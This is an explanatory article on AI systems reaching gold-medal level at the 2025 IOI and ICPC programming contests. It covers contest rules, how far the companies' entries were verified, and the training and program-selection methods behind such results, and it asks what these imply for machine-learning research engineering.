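# AI gold medals at the 2025 programming contests and what they say about research engineering

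## What are the two contests, and what does a research engineer do?

In competitive programming, people write short computer programs to solve precisely defined problems within a time limit. The two leading contests are the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), for school students, and the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), for university teams. According to the IOI's *Regulations* (2024), UNESCO sponsored the first olympiad in 1989, in Pravetz, Bulgaria. The ICPC grew out of a 1970 competition and held its first championship round in 1977.

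In August and September 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reported gold-medal-level results in both contests, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported one in the ICPC. A result is at gold-medal level if it equals or beats the lowest human result that won gold in the same contest. The results drew attention partly because of what they might show about research engineering, a different kind of programming in which people build, run, debug and speed up the code and experiments used to develop machine-learning systems. How much we can infer about that work from a contest medal depends on what the contests and the work each involve.

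### A contest problem

Problem J of the 2025 ICPC finals, "Stacking Cups", is a typical example. The statement is about a page long, and the online archive *ICPC 2025* has a copy. There are n cups. Cup number i is 2i − 1 cm tall, every cup has a base 1 cm thick, and each fits inside all the larger ones. Given n and a height h, the program must print an order for stacking all the cups that makes the tower exactly h cm high, or print "impossible" if no such order exists.

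There may be as many as 200,000 cups, h may be as large as 40 billion, and the program has two seconds to answer. ICPC (2025) also capped memory at 2 gigabytes for every problem at those finals. These limits account for much of the difficulty. Trying every order, the obvious method, would take too long. Just 20 cups have about 2.4 billion billion orders, and a program that tried a billion per second would need 77 years. The contestant has to find some regularity in the heights that makes the search unnecessary.

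The statement ends with two sample cases. For four cups and a height of 9, one correct answer is 7, 3, 5, 1. The 3 cm cup goes inside the 7 cm cup, and the 5 cm cup rests on the rim of the 3 cm cup and sticks out of the 7 cm one. For four cups and a height of 100, the answer is "impossible", because the tallest arrangement, with each cup standing on the next smaller one, reaches 16 cm.

A program earns nothing for getting the samples right. The judges decide whether it is correct and fast enough by running it on hidden tests, which contestants never see. These tests catch mistakes that the samples miss. For instance, a contestant might guess that the cups can be ordered to make a tower of any height between the lowest and highest possible. Both samples fit this guess, but it is wrong because three cups can make towers of 5, 6, 8 and 9 cm but not 7 cm.

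The verdict comes back during the contest, so teams can fix a rejected program and resubmit it, and most need to. According to the final scoreboard of the ICPC (2025), teams submitted 1,877 programs across all the problems, and the judges accepted 887. Of the 139 teams, 128 solved "Stacking Cups", the quickest after 35 minutes.

### The International Olympiad in Informatics

Each country may send up to four contestants to the IOI, where they compete as individuals. IOI regulations require contestants to have been at secondary school for most of the last four months of the previous year and to be no older than 20 on 1 July of the contest year. According to IOI statistics, the 2025 olympiad in Sucre, Bolivia, had 330 contestants from 84 countries.

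Under the IOI's 2025 rules, contestants compete on two days, with five hours each day to solve three tasks in the programming language C++. They have no books, phones, watches or internet access. Anyone who finds a task's wording unclear can ask the scientific committee a yes-or-no question, but the committee generally answers "yes" or "no" only if it considers the wording wrong, ambiguous or confusing. Each task is worth 100 points, for a maximum of 600 over the two days.

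Partial credit is a large part of the contest. Every task is divided into subtasks, which are easier versions of the problem with tighter limits on the input, and each subtask earns some of the points. In "Triple Peaks", a first-day task in 2025, the program receives the heights of a row of mountain peaks and must count the triples of peaks whose heights match the three distances between them. One subtask in the IOI's statement is worth 8 points and has at most 100 peaks, so a program can check all 161,700 triples. Another is worth 10 points and has up to 2,000 peaks, or about 1.3 billion triples. At the full size of 200,000 peaks there are more than a million billion triples, and only a much better method will finish in time, but a contestant who never finds it can still get a respectable score.

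A submission's score on a subtask is normally its lowest score on any of the subtask's hidden tests, so failing one test can reduce it to zero. But a contestant's total is the sum of their best scores on each subtask, even if those scores come from different submissions. In an example from the IOI's rules, one submission earns 30 points on the first subtask and 10 on the second, a later one earns 0 and 40, and the contestant's total is 70.

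Contestants may submit at most 50 programs for each task, and no more than one a minute until the last 15 minutes. A failed attempt does not lower their score. The system reports the score for every subtask and, if a subtask is not fully solved, the type of failure on one of the tests, such as a wrong output or a program that ran out of time, but it never shows the test itself.

Medals depend on rank. The gold threshold is the highest score that at least a twelfth of the contestants reach. In 2025 it was 438.30 points, and 28 people reached it. Roughly the next sixth receive silver, which started at 338.01 that year, and the next quarter receive bronze, which started at 252.00. The gold threshold changes with the difficulty of the tasks and the strength of the field, so raw scores from different years are a poor guide to who did better. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance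 in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) gives a gold threshold of only 361.12 for 2026.

### The ICPC World Finals

At the ICPC, each team of three students from one university shares a single computer for five hours. Teams reach the World Finals through regional contests. Each university may send only one team, and students who have already been in two finals may not compete. Contestants can write in C, C++, Java, Kotlin or Python. They may not bring electronic devices, but each team has copies of a reference document it prepared beforehand. The 2025 finals took place in Baku, Azerbaijan, on 4 September and had 12 problems.

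A program earns credit only if it passes every hidden test. If the judges reject it, the team learns only whether it failed to compile, crashed, ran too long or gave a wrong answer.

The ICPC ranks teams by the number of problems they solve and breaks ties by total time, which many contestants call penalty time. For each solved problem, the total includes the minutes from the start of the contest to the team's accepted submission, plus 20 minutes for each earlier rejected submission, unless the program failed to compile. Unsolved problems add no time. The top four teams receive gold medals, the next four silver, and the next four bronze.

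Time decided the last gold medal in 2025. St. Petersburg State University won with 11 problems, and the University of Tokyo and Beijing Jiaotong University followed with ten each. That left one gold medal for the fourteen teams that had solved nine. Tsinghua University took it with a total of 865 minutes, against 887 for Peking University. Tsinghua's total was 785 minutes of solving time plus 80 for four rejected programs. Peking had only one rejection but was slower, at 867 minutes plus 20. Two more rejections on problems it went on to solve would have left Tsinghua with silver. Its failed attempts at two other problems added no penalty because it never solved them.

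Reaching gold-medal level at the 2025 finals therefore meant solving ten problems, or nine in no more than 865 minutes. Ficek and colleagues set the threshold at nine problems regardless of time, which is slightly easier, since thirteen teams solved nine problems but did not win gold.

### Research engineering

Most of the machine-learning systems relevant here are language models. A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, which lets it write prose or code. Training on enormous amounts of text sets its parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine its predictions. A reasoning model is a language model that its developers have trained further to work through a problem at length before answering. They do this with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, such as a terminal for running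 commands. It works towards a goal one action at a time, using the result of each action to choose the next.

Each of these systems depends on a good deal of ordinary-looking software work, much of it on data. Ficek and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA set out to train models on contest problems and first had to build a data pipeline, a chain of programs that collects raw material and turns it into training data. They gathered 22,000 problems from 16 families of contests and from online platforms. Their software packaged each problem with its statement, limits, tests and reference solutions so that a computer could run and mark attempts at it, and they kept only the problems that were marked consistently. They also removed every problem they planned to use to evaluate the finished models. For the reinforcement learning, they divided 3,219 problems into a training set and a smaller validation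 set, keeping all the subtasks of a problem in the same set. Otherwise a model could have trained on an easier version of a validation problem, which would have inflated its score without producing an error message.

Research engineers also find out why training runs fail. Training changes a model's parameters in many small steps, each meant to lower the loss, a number that measures how bad the model's predictions are. Sometimes the loss instead rises sharply and does not come back down, which engineers call divergence. The steps may have been too large, a batch of data may have been corrupt, a calculation may have exceeded the range of numbers that the chip can store, or one machine among thousands may be faulty. These problems can look much alike on a graph. The engineer goes back to the last saved copy of the model, changes something and runs it again, and each try may tie up expensive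 hardware for hours.

Reinforcement learning only slightly improved the smaller of the two models that Ficek and colleagues built, raising its score from 46.7% to 48.5% of the IOI 2025 points. They suspect that the model's earlier training had left less to gain, and that the model could learn little from a single reward at the end of an attempt as long as 255,000 tokens (fragments of words).

Some of the work is only to make code run faster. Most large models run on graphics processors, or GPUs, chips that carry out thousands of calculations at once. A GPU kernel is a small program that performs one operation on a GPU, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers. The chip often spends more time moving numbers to and from memory than calculating with them, so an engineer may rewrite a kernel to do several steps each time it loads the numbers. The new version must give the same results,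 up to rounding, and run faster on the table sizes the model uses. Even a gain of a few per cent is useful when a company trains on thousands of chips for weeks.

Engineers also reproduce papers, which means rebuilding a published method and checking whether it gives the published result. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) reports 446.75 points on the IOI 2025 problems with an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The six problems have between 2 and 12 subtasks each. To repeat the experiment, an engineer must have the model write 5,000 programs for every subtask, generate test inputs to compare them on, rebuild the procedure that picks 50 submissions per problem, and mark these with the official graders. If the score came out at 380, the engineer would have to work out whether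 the cause was a bug, a setting that the paper mentions only in passing, or bad luck in the sampling.

The last example is designing an ablation, a run with one component removed or replaced to measure how much it contributes. Samadi and colleagues' method sorts the candidate programs into groups that behave alike and picks the program with the longest reasoning to represent each group. The model then compares the representatives in pairs, and the method ranks the groups by number of wins. When the researchers picked representatives at random instead, the score fell from 446.75 to 406.49, below the gold threshold. When they kept the original representatives but ranked the groups by average score, it fell to 441.11. They report only one score for each variant, so the drop of under six points could be chance, though the drop of 40 is probably real. A research engineer has to decide whether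 checking the smaller drop is worth the computing time.

People look to programming contests for signs that AI could do research engineering because a system that can do this work could help a laboratory build the next system sooner. That system may be better at the work again, so AI development may speed itself up. A contest offers an early, public sign of coding skill on new problems, with human results for comparison. *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025) announced Google DeepMind's result and made a broad claim about what it shows. It said that the ICPC requires understanding a hard problem, planning a solution in steps and coding it without error, and that these "are the same skills needed in many scientific and engineering fields", such as drug and microchip design. The obvious doubt is that a contest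 problem comes with its goal, limits and tests already settled, while an engineer whose training run diverges has to work much of that out alone.

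## What did AI systems score at the 2025 contests, and under what conditions?

OpenAI had the best AI result at both contests in 2025. At the IOI, its system outscored all but five of the 330 contestants. At the ICPC World Finals, it solved all 12 problems, one more than the winning student team, and Google DeepMind's system solved 10. The companies ran the systems themselves, and the organisers could confirm only part of what happened.

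### Sixth place at the IOI

OpenAI announced its IOI result in August. OpenAI researcher Sheryl Hsu said the system placed sixth overall and first among the AI entrants, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad*. That rank is ahead of 23 of the 28 human gold medallists.

The system was an ensemble, a group of models that work on the same problems. OpenAI had not trained any of them specially for the IOI. The strongest had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad a few weeks earlier, and OpenAI reused it unchanged. The system reached the 98th percentile of contestants, up from the 49th for the company's 2024 entry, which OpenAI had tuned heavily for the IOI. The 2025 system worked under the students' time and submission limits. By OpenAI's account, it could run code in a terminal and had no internet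 access.

Whether anyone checked that an AI system was offline depended on how the company entered. According to the minutes of the olympiad's governing committee (IOI, 2025), one AI company competed on site in Sucre, where staff could make sure that its system was offline. Two others competed remotely, starting an hour after the students each day, and the committee described remote entries as "verified only by the honour system". The minutes don't name the companies, but The Decoder reports that OpenAI competed remotely.

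The committee also decided what the companies could say in public. The on-site company could say that IOI staff had verified that its entry involved no meaningful human interaction. Online entrants could say that they had kept to the students' time and submission limits, but they had to add that nobody had supervised their entry or checked it for human involvement. OpenAI entered online, so nobody independently verified that its system placed sixth without human help.

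The organisers had a financial interest in the AI entries. The treasurer told the committee that AI companies were paying substantial sums under private sponsorship agreements. Several members accepted that people would try AI on the problems after the contest, but were uneasy about AI competing at the same time as the students. One recalled a backlash at the mathematical olympiad over AI companies' involvement and hoped that AI would not take over the headlines. The committee made the companies wait until a week after the closing ceremony to publish, and the IOI had to approve their wording.

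### Twelve and ten problems at the ICPC

At the ICPC finals on 4 September, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems within the five hours. Mostafa Rohaninejad of OpenAI said that the system's first answer was correct for 11 problems and that it solved the hardest on its ninth submission (quoted in Willison, 2025), which makes 20 submissions in all.

Students came close to that accuracy. On the ICPC scoreboard, the winners from St. Petersburg submitted 21 programs to solve 11 problems. The University of Tokyo submitted 11 to solve ten, and got nine right on the first try. OpenAI's eight rejected programs would have added 160 minutes to its total time, but the penalty could not have changed its place because no student team solved 12 problems.

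GPT-5, which OpenAI had released to the public in August, and an unreleased experimental reasoning model wrote OpenAI's programs. The experimental model also chose which programs to submit. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*, GPT-5 supplied eleven of the accepted answers and the experimental model the twelfth. *How OpenAI Trained for Its Big Coding Victory* (Crouse, 2025), which drew on an interview with OpenAI's research lead, Ahmed El-Kishky, reported that the experimental model solved the last problem on its second attempt. The two accounts are consistent if GPT-5 wrote the first seven of the nine submissions for that problem.

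Someone with a ChatGPT account could not necessarily have matched GPT-5's eleven answers. El-Kishky said that both models tried the problems several times, so the first program submitted was not necessarily the first one written. Romero (2025), in *A Tandem of GPT-5 And [Mystery Model] Has Beaten the Best Human*, pointed out that the number of GPT-5's attempts was unknown and suggested that the model choosing among them supplied most of the system's intelligence. That may give GPT-5 too little credit, since the experimental model could not have picked a correct GPT-5 program unless GPT-5 had written one. But the result would look the same whether GPT-5 wrote a correct program on every second try or once in a thousand, and a model that did so on every second try would be far more useful.

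After the contest, a user of Hacker News, a programmers' discussion site, gave Problem A to GPT-5. The model ran for almost eight minutes and returned an empty placeholder. A single try proves little, and other users suspected a bug or the wrong version of the model, but the system used in the contest was more than the public product.

Google DeepMind entered an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a reasoning system available to subscribers in a lighter version. Lin and Cheng report that it solved eight problems in 45 minutes and two more within three hours, for a total time of 677 minutes. This would have put it second, behind St. Petersburg, which solved 11 problems, and ahead of Tokyo, which also solved ten but had a total time of 1,116 minutes.

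The system started ten minutes after the students. If Google DeepMind measured its times from that later start, counting from the students' start would add ten minutes for each of the ten solved problems. That would raise the total from 677 to 777 minutes, still far below Tokyo's. On Codeforces, a website for programming contests, a commenter in a thread started by jonathanirvings counted 17 submissions for the ten problems. If that is right, 140 of the 677 minutes were penalties for rejected programs.

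Gemini's most striking success was Problem C, which no student team solved. The task was to work out how far to open each duct in a network so that liquid fills a set of reservoirs as quickly as possible, and Gemini had an accepted program within half an hour. Most students may have skipped the problem, since only four of the 139 teams submitted anything for it, one program each. The St. Petersburg team never tried it because it didn't finish its eleventh problem until two minutes before the end. According to a Hacker News user, a former contestant said that each year's finals include one problem that experienced teams leave until last because it takes so long.

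The scoreboard is some evidence that Problem C was hard all the same. Peking University had solved nine problems by the 183rd minute but submitted nothing more in the almost two hours it had left for the other three. Tsinghua University solved its ninth even earlier, and its one program for Problem C failed.

However, students solved both of the problems that Gemini failed to solve. El-Kishky said of the contest as a whole that some problems were hard for people and easier for AI, and others the reverse. So a system with a gold-level total may still lack some abilities expected of a human medallist.

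### Which conditions were the same?

The table compares the conditions for the students and the AI systems. Most of the information about the AI systems' conditions comes from the companies that entered them.

| Condition | IOI contestant | OpenAI at the IOI | ICPC team | OpenAI at the ICPC | Gemini at the ICPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 5 hours on each of 2 days | Same, starting an hour later | 5 hours | 5 hours | 5 hours, starting 10 minutes later |
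| Submissions | 50 per task | 50 per task | No limit, but time penalties | Same rules; 20 used | Same rules; 17 used, by one count |
| Internet | No | No, according to OpenAI | No | No, according to OpenAI | ICPC rules, according to Google DeepMind |
| Running code before submitting | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Parallel attempts | One person | Several models | Three people | Two models, several attempts each | Several agents |
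| Computing power | One computer | Not disclosed | One shared computer | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

The problems in every contest were new, and the companies had trained their models beforehand, so the models could not have memorised the solutions. This is the main advantage of a live contest over a test on old problems. Lin and Cheng say that a similar version of Gemini reached gold-medal level on the 2023 and 2024 finals in internal tests, but that result is weaker evidence because those problems and discussions of them had been online for a year or more.

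Ticong (2025), in *OpenAI and Google DeepMind Outshine Students at World's Top Coding Contest*, reported that the AI entries were also judged with the same test cases, memory limits and hardware as the student teams' entries. "Hardware" here means the computer on which the judges ran the finished programs. If a problem had a two-second time limit, an AI system's program had two seconds on the same kind of machine as a student's. The models that wrote the programs were free to use far more powerful hardware.

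The amount of extra computing power is unknown, and this was the main complaint in the Hacker News discussion. One user compared the extra computing power to giving a human team a week instead of five hours. The user also noted that students may bring only a 25-page reference document and must retype any code they use from it, while a model has been trained on an enormous amount of code. The user thought it would be embarrassing to fail to win gold with a week and the internet.

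Others found that hard to believe. One had prepared for months with an ICPC team, solved three of the 12 problems, and said the team had no idea how to approach the rest. Another week would not have helped such a team much. Peking's last two hours suggest that even very strong contestants can stop finding solutions, however much time they have left. More computing power may still help a model where more time would not help a tired team, because it lets the model make many separate attempts, each starting from a different idea.

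Several users thought the dispute was irrelevant. One compared it to complaining that an early car had beaten a horse by having more horsepower. On this view, people will use whatever gives the better result, and the natural limit to hold constant is time. That is reasonable for judging whether a machine can solve such problems at all, but less helpful for deciding whether it is a better contestant than a student.

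The comparison of total times is especially weak. Three students share one computer, so while one types a solution the others can only think or work on paper. An AI system can work on all 12 problems at once. The ICPC adds up the time to each accepted program, so working in parallel saves time on almost every problem. The gap between Gemini's 677 minutes and Tokyo's 1,116 may therefore reflect the shared keyboard more than skill. The number of problems solved is a better measure of skill, though parallel attempts may have raised that too.

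For research engineering, the missing cost figures matter more than fairness to the students. An employer would not mind a system that wrote a thousand programs and threw away 999, as long as it cost less than an engineer and something could reliably pick out the good one. Without those figures, nobody outside the companies could tell in September 2025 whether the systems were close to practical use or expensive demonstrations. For a sense of scale, NVIDIA used up to 760 of its GPUs when it ran its own system on the IOI problems during the 2026 olympiad, according to Ficek and colleagues. They describe the result as a comparison under equal time and submission limits but not equal resources, which also fits the 2025 entries.

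### What the ICPC confirmed

According to Lin and Cheng, the ICPC confirmed that Gemini's submitted solutions were complete and accepted, but did not validate the system, the processes or the underlying model. The ICPC's executive director, Bill Poucher, praised the result in Google DeepMind's announcement.

The ICPC also published a page on OpenAI's entry, and commenters in the Codeforces thread quoted parts of it. According to those passages, the models solved all 12 problems "under ICPC oversight", in a special environment for testing AI that the organisers had added to the judging system, and OpenAI's team "was not limited by the more restrictive Championship environment". One commenter concluded that Google DeepMind had worked in something close to a copy of the students' contest, while OpenAI had looser conditions. Another wondered what the oversight had involved. The quoted passages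 do not settle either point, but they seem to conflict with OpenAI's statement, as The Decoder reported it, that its system competed under the same conditions as the students.

These gaps affect some claims more than others. Both companies published their programs, and whether a program passes the hidden tests doesn't depend on who or what wrote it. But outsiders have to trust the companies about whether humans helped, whether the models had internet access, and how many attempts they made. Covert human help seems unlikely on Problem C, at least, since a helper would have had to solve in half an hour a problem that 139 strong teams could not solve in five hours. Ten days after the announcement, when Willison was trying to find out what tools OpenAI's models had used, El-Kishky said that they could compile and test code but had no internet access.

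### How quickly expectations changed

In June 2025, three months before the ICPC finals, *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues) tested language models on a set of contest problems, and olympiad medallists helped analyse the results. With one attempt at each problem and no tools, the best model solved 53% of the medium-difficulty problems, and none of the leading models solved any of the hard ones. AI systems did much better at that summer's contests than these results suggested.

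The conditions explain part of the difference. The contest systems included unreleased models, could run their code and made several attempts at each problem, and an IOI or ICPC set includes easier problems. But models were also improving quickly. In 2026, Ficek and colleagues tested open-weight models, which anyone can download. GLM-5.2 solved 83.8% of the LiveCodeBench Pro problems with a single attempt at each, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 78.2%. Both figures combine all levels of difficulty, so they cannot be compared directly with the zero for hard problems. The best closed models, which the study did not include, would probably do better.

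Open-weight models also caught up on the 2025 contest problems. Before the end of that year, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported gold-medal-level results for its model DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale on both the IOI and the ICPC problems. By 2026 NVIDIA had reached the same level with Nemotron-Cascade 2, which uses only 3 billion of its parameters at a time. The problems were already public when these models were tested, so the results lack the main safeguard of a live contest. But they make OpenAI's unsupervised IOI result easier to believe, because other laboratories reached gold-medal level on the same tasks within months, with models that outsiders can examine and run.

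People following the contests also had to revise their views. A Hacker News user remembered being sure, a couple of years earlier, that language models would never solve new problems of this difficulty. In the Codeforces thread, one commenter said OpenAI's ICPC result was the first time an AI had beaten everyone present at a major contest. OpenAI had previously finished behind five people at the IOI and one at the finals of AtCoder, a Japanese contest site. In 2026, NVIDIA's system outscored the top IOI contestant in a run that the organisers did not supervise.

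The best open-weight models in the 2026 tests still fell short of gold when they gave a single answer per problem. GLM-5.2 averaged 66.0% of the IOI 2025 points, or 396 out of 600, about 42 short of gold. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 69.6% of the ICPC problems on average, or between eight and nine of the 12, and gold took at least nine. To reach gold-medal level, models like these need several attempts at each problem and a good way of choosing among them.

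## How does a language model solve a contest problem?

In Problem C of the 2025 ICPC finals, which Gemini solved and no student team did, a factory sends a steady stream of liquid into the top station of a network, and the liquid runs downhill to one, two or three reservoirs. Each station has one or more outgoing ducts, and the operator can split the flow among them in any proportion. Each duct delivers fixed percentages of its flow to lower stations or reservoirs, and may lose some on the way. The program must find the splits that maximize the flow to the reservoir that receives the least, and print that flow as a percentage of the factory's output.

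*ICPC 2025* reproduces the problem statement, including a sample case small enough to solve by hand. The case has one station, two reservoirs and three ducts. Duct A delivers 50% of its flow to the left reservoir, duct B delivers 50% to the right, and duct C delivers 40% to the left and 60% to the right. If all the liquid goes down C, the left reservoir gets only 40%. Sending two sevenths of the liquid down A and the rest down C gives both reservoirs about 42.86%, the best possible result.

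The largest networks have 10,000 stations and 20,000 ducts, and the program has 12 seconds. It can't try every setting, because each station can split its flow in infinitely many ways.

Lin and Cheng describe how Gemini avoided this problem. It gave each reservoir a priority value, which sets how much that reservoir counts. If the priorities add up to 1, the score is the weighted average of the amounts reaching the reservoirs. In the small example, with priorities of 0.5 each, sending everything down A or B scores 25, and sending everything down C scores 50. Sending all the flow down the best duct always scores at least as well as splitting it, so there are only a few choices to consider at each station.

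Gemini found the best ducts by dynamic programming, a standard technique in which a program solves the small parts of a problem first and stores the answers to use in larger parts. The program starts at the lowest station, whose ducts lead only to reservoirs, and works out the score of its best duct. Then it moves up one station at a time. At each station it already has the scores of all the lower ones, so one pass through the network gives the best score for the whole factory.

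For any priorities, the best score is at least as high as the true answer, because an average can't be lower than the smallest number in it. In the example, equal priorities give 50, which is too high. The minimax theorem, a result from game theory, implies that the best score equals the true answer for some choice of priorities, so the program has to find the priorities that make the best score as low as possible. In the example, these are 6/7 for the left reservoir and 1/7 for the right, which give ducts A and C a score of 42.86 each and B only about 7.

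The last step is to search for those priorities. A graph of the best score against the priorities is shaped like a bowl, with no separate dips where the search could get stuck, so Gemini could use ternary search. This method compares the heights at two points, one third and two thirds of the way across the range. The lowest point can't lie in the outer third next to the higher of the two, so the program drops that third and repeats. Forty repetitions shrink the range to less than a ten-millionth of its original width. With three reservoirs, the program has to choose only two priorities because all three add up to 1, and it runs one search inside another.

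A worked solution in *ICPC 2025* uses the same approach with a close relative of ternary search. It makes about 6,700 passes through the network, or at most 1.3 billion small steps, which a fast program can do in 12 seconds. Each additional reservoir would multiply the work by about 80, so the limit of three was probably a hint to contestants who knew the method.

All of these techniques are in textbooks. The hard part was recognizing in time that they fit a problem about ducts. Lin and Cheng say that several Gemini agents each proposed a solution, ran code and tests in a terminal, and revised their work based on all the attempts. They say less about the training, only that it included reinforcement learning on some of the hardest problems programmers have faced. Other laboratories have published more detail.

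### Training on programs that pass

A language model learns programming from the code in its training text, but that alone does not make it good at contests, so developers usually train it further to imitate worked solutions. Ficek and colleagues trained a smaller model on 1.2 million examples of reasoning and code written by a stronger one, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This raised the smaller model's average score for a single answer on the IOI 2025 problems from 130 to 280 points out of 600. Developers can filter such examples automatically. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept only reasoning that led to correct code when a problem came with tests.

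Reinforcement learning then lets the model learn from its own attempts. It needs a verifiable reward, a training signal that a program can compute, such as whether code passes its tests, so nobody has to read the model's programs or explain what was wrong with them. At each step, Ficek and colleagues had the model write 16 programs for each of 64 problems. Their software compiled and ran all 1,024 programs and gave each a reward of 1 for full marks or 0 for anything less. The training algorithm then adjusted the model's parameters to make the reasoning and code of the successful attempts more likely, and those of the failed attempts less likely.

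The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the others at the same problem. If 4 of the 16 programs pass, the average reward is 0.25, so each passing program is 0.75 above average and each failing one is 0.25 below. The model learns from these differences. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the problem despite the large amount of computation used on it.

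Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derived that if c of the G attempts in a group pass, the strength of GRPO's update is proportional to √(c(G − c))/G. For a group of 16, this is 0.5 when eight pass, 0.43 when four pass, 0.24 when one passes, and zero when all pass or all fail. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that all attempts pass or all fail is p^G + (1 − p)^G. For a group of 16, that chance is almost zero when the model succeeds half the time and 85% when it succeeds one time in a hundred. Using recorded success rates for 215,608 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick found that 44% of groups of eight would produce no update.

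Developers can reduce the waste. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, discard the unanimous groups and keep sampling until every problem in the batch has both successes and failures. This makes each update more useful but doesn't help with problems the model never solves. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls these problems the "dead zone". It gives the model the beginning of a correct solution and lets the model finish it, which makes some of these problems solvable.

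Ficek and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning added only 11 points to their small model partly because the method mainly helps with problems a model can already sometimes solve. When they applied it to the original model without the worked solutions, 30 steps raised the score from 21.7% to only 24.9% of the points.

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) compares OpenAI's models by their ratings in simulated Codeforces contests, where ratings work much like those in chess. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, had a rating of 808. The reasoning model o1 reached 1,673, and o3, which was trained with far more reinforcement learning than o1, reached 2,724, above 99.8% of human competitors.

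These results do not really conflict. NVIDIA chose a version of its small model after only 39 steps of reinforcement learning, while OpenAI made reinforcement learning a central part of training. But NVIDIA's model had just been trained to imitate a strong reasoning model, so it probably picked up much of what that model had learned through reinforcement learning.

### Many attempts at one problem

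A model that rarely solves a problem may still solve it if it tries often enough. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, then k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 0.01, the chance of at least one success is about 39% with 50 attempts and 87% with 200. A model that succeeds on average once in 10,000 attempts has about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 5,000.

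The formula applies to one problem at a time, and using an average success rate in it can be misleading. Suppose a model solves one problem on 2% of attempts and never solves another. Its average success rate is 1%, for which the formula gives an 87% chance of success in 200 attempts. With 200 attempts at each problem, the model will almost certainly solve the first, but more attempts don't help with the second because it has no chance of solving it. It therefore solves about half of the problems, not 87%.

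Generating thousands of programs also means that the system has to pick out a correct one without seeing the hidden tests. One of 5,000 programs may be correct, but the IOI accepts only 50 submissions for each task, and rejected programs can add penalty time at the ICPC.

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes an early system from DeepMind that wrote an enormous number of programs for each problem and discarded those that failed the example tests in the statement. AlphaCode then ran the remaining programs on additional inputs and grouped the ones that behaved alike, since submitting two programs that do the same thing wastes a submission. It submitted at most ten programs per problem. In simulations of ten Codeforces contests, it finished on average within the top 54.3% of participants, which is about the level of a middling competitor.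 No earlier system had reached that level.

### From hand-built selection to learned checking

OpenAI took a similar approach at the 2024 IOI with o1-ioi, a version of o1 with extra training on programming. The system split each task into subtasks and wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask. To compare these programs, the model wrote others to produce random test inputs and to check that those inputs obeyed the rules of the task. The system accepted an input if it passed at least 75% of the checks.

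The system grouped programs that gave the same output on all 256 inputs. It ranked the groups with a formula that combined a learned estimate of quality with penalties for failed tests, which OpenAI had tuned on tasks from earlier years. The system then submitted programs from the highest-ranked groups, starting with the hardest subtasks.

With 50 submissions for each task, o1-ioi scored 213 points. Picking 50 programs at random would have scored 156 on average, so the system's selection method added 57 points. When OpenAI later allowed 10,000 submissions for each task, the score rose to 362.14, just above the gold threshold of about 360. The model had written enough good programs for a gold-medal score, but the system missed many of them when it could submit only 50 for each task.

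Some of the simplest methods for selecting programs are also the most useful. On Codeforces, o1-ioi had a rating of 1,807 without selection. Rejecting programs that failed the public example tests raised its rating to 2,092, and the full selection procedure added only another 122 points.

OpenAI dropped most of the hand-built procedure for o3. It gave the model whole tasks, generated 1,024 attempts for each one, and submitted the 50 that had used the most computation. This scored 395.64 points on the 2024 IOI tasks. OpenAI ran the test after the contest, but the model's training data ended before the contest, and OpenAI searched that data for the tasks.

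The model did more of the checking itself. In one example, o3 wrote two programs for the same problem, a fast one to submit and a slow one that tried every possibility. The slow program would have run out of time on the full-size tests, but it was easy to get right, so o3 ran both on small random inputs and compared the answers. The same check would catch the mistaken guess that every height between the lowest and highest is possible in "Stacking Cups". Three cups can be stacked in only six orders, and none makes a tower of 7 cm.

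OpenAI says that nobody programmed this strategy into o3 and that it emerged during reinforcement learning. That is plausible, since a model that catches its own mistakes gets more rewards. But o3 also had more training and newer data than o1-ioi, so the 183 extra points do not measure the value of self-checking alone. Something outside the model also still had to reduce 1,024 programs to 50.

In *RefineRL*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to check themselves more directly. Their system runs each program on the public tests. If the program fails one, the model receives the details and tries again. If the program passes them all, the model must still look for errors, slow steps and shortcuts that work only on those tests.

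After training on material from about 4,500 problems, their 4-billion-parameter models did better with this procedure than 32-billion-parameter models that answered once. The small models had several chances at each problem, so their advantage reflects rechecking rather than better first answers.

### GenCluster: write 5,000 programs and hold a tournament

OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed little about how their 2025 systems chose what to submit, but NVIDIA has published two complete methods. Samadi and colleagues used the first, GenCluster (October 2025), to reach gold-medal level on the IOI 2025 tasks with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

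GenCluster treats each of the 39 subtasks as a separate problem and works in four stages:

1. The model writes 5,000 programs for the subtask, and the system discards any that do not compile.
2. The model writes 100 programs that generate test inputs and 100 that check them. The system collects 100 inputs that at least 75% of the checkers approve, runs every candidate on them, and groups the candidates whose outputs are identical.
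3. One program represents each group in a tournament. In every match the model reads two programs and judges which is better. Each group plays ten matches against random opponents, with the order of presentation varied because models tend to favour a particular position.
4. The system submits programs from the groups with the most wins, beginning with the last and usually hardest subtask. When it has solved a subtask, it moves to the next.

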